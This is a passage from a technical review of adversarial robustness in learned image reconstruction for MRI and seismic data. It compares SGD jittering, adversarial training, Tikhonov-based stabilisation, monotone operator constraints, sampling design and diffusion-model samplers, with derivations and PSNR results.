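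Two theorems compare the network that minimizes the SGD jittering loss with the network that minimizes the standard loss. Both assume denoising (A is the identity), normally distributed noise, and a twice-differentiable network. In Theorem 7.4, the image x changes by a small random amount g, and the network should return x + g. Its expected error is then no higher after SGD jittering than after standard training. Theorem 7.5 gives the same result for random noise e in the measurement, when the network should still return x. Neither theorem covers worst-case perturbations. The proof of Theorem 7.5 also ends with the added condition that both networks have the same clean error.

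The earlier denoising model casts doubt on these theorems. Let the average image energy be 1 and the noise energy 0.16, and let g and e each have energy 0.1. Standard training multiplies the measurement by 0.862. The best factor for returning x + g is 0.873, because g adds to the image energy. The best factor for removing e is 0.794, because e adds to the noise energy. Changing the factor from 0.862 in either direction therefore increases one of the two errors, so both theorems can hold in this model only if SGD jittering learns the same denoiser as standard training.

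SGD jittering does not reduce the loss of accuracy when v is linear. A stronger correction also damps the injected noise, so SGD jittering shrinks the output more than standard training does, which contradicts Theorem 7.4. The proofs omit a cross term in the loss between the injected noise and the network's response to it. Any advantage of SGD jittering must therefore come from ways real networks fall short of the ideal. Guan and Davenport suggest that the noise helps training escape local minima.

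The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In the simplest one, a network learns to recover the point (0, 0) from noisy copies of it. Under attack, the network's outputs clustered more tightly with SGD jittering or adversarial training than with standard training. SGD jittering was also the most accurate when the true point moved slightly, to (0.005, 0). But the training data for this task has only one correct answer, so it cannot produce conflicting targets.

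The other two tasks are more realistic. Seismic deconvolution uses recorded sound waves to recover reflections from underground rock layers, and the MRI task reconstructs single-coil fastMRI knee scans from a quarter of the measurements. All the networks had the same ten-step architecture. The table gives average PSNR in dB, with attacks of length up to 1. The last column is for knee scans with a giant cell tumour, a feature absent from the training data.

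| Training | Seismic, clean | Seismic, attacked | MRI, clean | MRI, attacked | MRI, tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.64 | 28.85 | 28.21 | 25.68 | 29.92 |
| Adversarial | 33.50 | 30.27 | 27.68 | 27.17 | 27.74 |
| Ordinary jittering | 32.92 | 30.10 | 28.18 | 25.05 | 29.97 |
| SGD jittering | 35.10 | 29.89 | 28.22 | 26.77 | 30.36 |

On both seismic data and MRI, SGD jittering achieved about 73% of adversarial training's improvement in dB under attack. It lost no accuracy on clean inputs, while adversarial training lost 1.1 dB on the seismic data and 0.5 dB on MRI. Adversarial training lost 2.2 dB on the tumour scans. In the seismic task, it also failed to recover a faint extra rock layer that SGD jittering reproduced.

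In a second MRI architecture, which passes each updated image through a learned clean-up step, SGD jittering outperformed adversarial training even under attack (27.56 dB versus 26.78 dB). An ideal adversarially trained network would have the lowest robust risk, so adversarial training probably did not reach the optimum. The comparison also used only one training budget, ε = 1, and adversarial training with a smaller budget might have given a balance between accuracy and robustness similar to that of SGD jittering.

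SGD jittering adds almost no training time. On MRI, it processed 5.27 items per second, compared with 5.23 for standard training and 0.25 for adversarial training. But SGD jittering requires a known forward operator and a search for the right noise level.

### Stabilised inputs and smoother targets

Evangelista and colleagues start from a trade-off for linear problems with enough measurements to determine the image. Let η now be the largest reconstruction error on noise-free data. They define a stability constant C as the largest value of

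(error under noise e − η) / ‖e‖

for noise of length up to ε. If every image is possible and the smallest singular value of A is s, their theorem implies

C ≥ 1/s − 2η/ε.

Here, a method counts as stable if C is below 1. With s = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, a stable method must therefore have a clean error of more than 4.95 on at least one image. This is a severe restriction for ill-conditioned operators.

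Two proposed methods allow some of this error in return for stability. The first processes the measurements with three steps of an iterative Tikhonov solver before passing them to the network. Three steps restore the strongly measured components but hardly amplify the weak ones, where noise does the most damage. The second replaces the correct images used as training targets with Tikhonov reconstructions of the noisy data. The network then learns to imitate a stable method and can be trained without correct images.

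The experiments used a U-Net to deblur greyscale photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, with 2,503 for training and 1,111 for testing. After noise-free training, the largest error on noise-free inputs was 8.3. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 raised the largest error to about 102. Preprocessing reduced the error under noise to about 17 but nearly doubled the noise-free error, to 16.2.

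Training with noise of 0.025 made the plain network far more stable. The table gives the largest error on the test photographs, calculated from the accuracy and stability constants that Evangelista and colleagues report.

| Method | No noise | Noise 0.025 | Noise 0.06 | Noise 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jittered network | 14.1 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 41.0 |
| Jittered network with preprocessing | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 |
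| Network with Tikhonov targets | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| Tikhonov targets and preprocessing | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 29.3 |
| Tikhonov reconstruction alone | 21.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 |

The most accurate method on clean data is the least accurate at the highest noise level. Training the network to reproduce Tikhonov reconstructions helps only when the noise is well above the training level, and even then the network is hardly better than the Tikhonov method itself. All these tests used random noise. The methods tolerated stronger noise than expected, but the tests don't show how they respond to a worst-case perturbation.

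### Does local monotonicity avoid the loss?

Another approach limits how sensitive the network can be. *Accelerated parallel MRI using memory efficient and robust monotone operator learning (MOL)* repeats a reconstruction step until the image stops changing. Apart from a weight on the first term, the final image then satisfies

Aᵀ(Ax − y) + F(x) = 0,

where F contains the learned network. The operator F is monotone with constant m > 0 if

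(F(x) − F(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ m‖x − x′‖²

for every pair of images. To see why this gives stability, take two measurements y and y′ with reconstructions x and x′. Subtracting their equations and multiplying by x − x′ gives

m‖x − x′‖² ≤ ‖A(x − x′)‖ · ‖y − y′‖ − ‖A(x − x′)‖² ≤ ‖y − y′‖²/4.

The output can therefore change by at most 1/(2√m) times the change in the measurements. This is also the largest possible gain of Tikhonov regularisation with t = m.

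The guarantee also restricts accuracy. Recovering both of Gottschling and colleagues' tumour signals exactly requires a ratio of at least 72, so m could be at most 0.00005. With m = 0.1, the error on at least one signal would be 49% of the tumour. *Accelerated parallel MRI using memory efficient and robust monotone operator learning (MOL)* (2023) enforces monotonicity by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, and notes that a smaller limit worsens performance. A damping factor in each step permits a larger limit, which recovers some of the performance.

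Guan and Davenport's MRI experiment tested a related constraint, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can enlarge its input. It raised PSNR under attack from 25.68 to 27.09 dB but lowered PSNR without an attack from 28.21 to 27.71 dB, about as much as adversarial training did.

Heckel and colleagues write in their review that a global monotonicity constraint often reduces performance, but that a local one, which applies only around realistic images, improves robustness without this loss. *Local monotone operator learning using non-monotone operators* (2023) introduces the local method they refer to. On fourfold accelerated multi-coil knee scans, its images were comparable in quality to those of MoDL, an unrolled network without the constraint. They were also better than those of the globally constrained method, and the local method kept that method's robustness.

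This is good evidence that the global constraint was stricter than necessary. A local constraint permits abrupt changes far from realistic images, where they do little harm, and lets the network respond differently to different patients. But "comparable" quality on one kind of scan does not establish that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. The robustness test also measured the largest change found in the reconstruction, not the largest error, so a network that loses the same detail with and without the perturbation would score well.

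For the tumour signals, a local constraint cannot make the network robust without reducing its accuracy. The network can satisfy a constraint that covers only a small neighbourhood of each signal and still be vulnerable to the perturbation that turns one signal's measurement into the other's. Extending the constraint to cover that perturbation makes the network less accurate. The review's claim is therefore plausible for scans without such close pairs of measurements, but it cannot hold for every set of images.

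### More measurements, or better ones

Additional measurements can move different images further apart. If a scanner adds measurements A₂x to the existing Ax, the squared distance between two images' measurements becomes

‖A(x − x′)‖² + ‖A₂(x − x′)‖²,

which is never smaller than before. Ordinary noise also becomes longer in total, but not along the line between the two measurements. This remedy therefore reduces the conflict itself, unlike changes to the loss function.

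A small amount of extra information can be enough. The Fourier measurements in the tumour example capture about 0.02% of the tumour's energy. At a perturbation budget of 0.006, an ideal robust network has to average the two signals. Capturing about another 0.07% would place the two signals' measurements more than 0.012 apart, and the network could then recover both signals under every permitted perturbation.

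Taking more measurements makes an MRI scan longer or, in CT, usually increases the dose of radiation. Researchers also have to retrain the network for the new measurements, because extra data can make an existing network's reconstructions worse, as Antun and colleagues found.

Choosing the measurements better avoids the longer scan. Heckel and colleagues describe methods that optimise the sampling locations φ together with the network weights θ:

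minimise over θ and φ: Σ ‖f(A_φ xᵢ) − xᵢ‖².

LOUPE, for example, learns how densely to sample each part of k-space, while J-MODL treats the sampling locations as continuous variables. Some later methods also keep within the limits on how fast the scanner's magnets can change their fields. The review reports significant benefits from optimising sampling and reconstruction together, but gives no results for worst-case perturbations.

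The objective also averages over patients, so measurements that would help show a rare tumour do little to reduce it. Replacing the squared error in this objective with the robust risk, or giving rare lesions more weight, could change which measurements are chosen. If the number of measurements is fixed, taking more samples of fine detail also means taking fewer elsewhere.

### Returning several images

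A network can avoid showing an average by returning several plausible images. In posterior sampling, each output is a random draw from the distribution of images given the measurements, which Bayes' rule expresses as

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x).

A reconstruction method can combine two factors: how well an image fits the measurements and how common such an image is. Diffusion models can supply the second factor. Each time the model removes some noise, the method then adjusts the image to fit the measurements better.

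If a healthy signal and one with a tumour explain the data equally well, an ideal sampler returns a complete tumour in half its outputs and none in the rest. The reader sees two realistic possibilities instead of an average of the two. But the proportions are the same whether or not the patient has a tumour, so the reader still cannot tell from the samples which is true.

A single sample has, on average, twice the squared error of the conditional mean, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. Averaging n samples reduces the error to (1 + 1/n) times the minimum, but brings back the blend that sampling was meant to avoid. It can take many samples to show a rare detail. If the data leave a 1% chance of a tumour, 20 samples have only an 18% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance takes about 300.

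Sampling does not guarantee robustness either. In the two-image example, if the sampler assumes the same noise as in jittering, each image's share of the samples equals its weight in the jittered network's average. If a perturbation gives the wrong image 99% of the weight, 99% of the samples will show that image. Nearly all the samples would then match, which would give the reader false confidence.

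### Diffusion models can be unstable too

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, tested whether harmful perturbations affect a diffusion model. They trained the diffusion model and two conventional networks, I-RIM and ResUnet++, on 13,651 brain scans and tested all three on 108 scans. Searching directly for the diffusion model's worst perturbation takes a lot of computation, because each reconstruction requires 2,000 evaluations of its network. They therefore designed perturbations against one of the conventional networks and applied them to the diffusion model.

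A perturbation designed against ResUnet++, and 1% as large as the measurements, distorted the grey matter in the diffusion model's reconstruction. Larger perturbations produced an artefact resembling random noise, which Han and colleagues consider harder to detect than the conventional networks' artefacts. Because these perturbations were not designed against the diffusion model, a search that targeted it directly could find more damaging ones.

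Part of the effect may occur because this model's data-consistency setting copies the measured coefficients into the image unchanged, including any perturbation. A setting that allows for measurement errors might be less sensitive. The study does not compare the perturbations with random noise of the same length, or report whether repeated samples from the same perturbed data differ. Such differences could warn a clinician that a structure is uncertain.

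A later comparison is more favourable to diffusion models. In Guan and Davenport's MRI experiment, a standard diffusion model fell from 28.17 dB on clean data to 27.13 dB under attack, a loss of 1.0 dB. The unrolled network with standard training had almost the same clean accuracy but lost 2.5 dB. The diffusion model needed about ten times as many parameters as the unrolled networks. Guan and Davenport do not explain how they attacked the diffusion model's many steps, so a weak attack could account for some of its apparent robustness.
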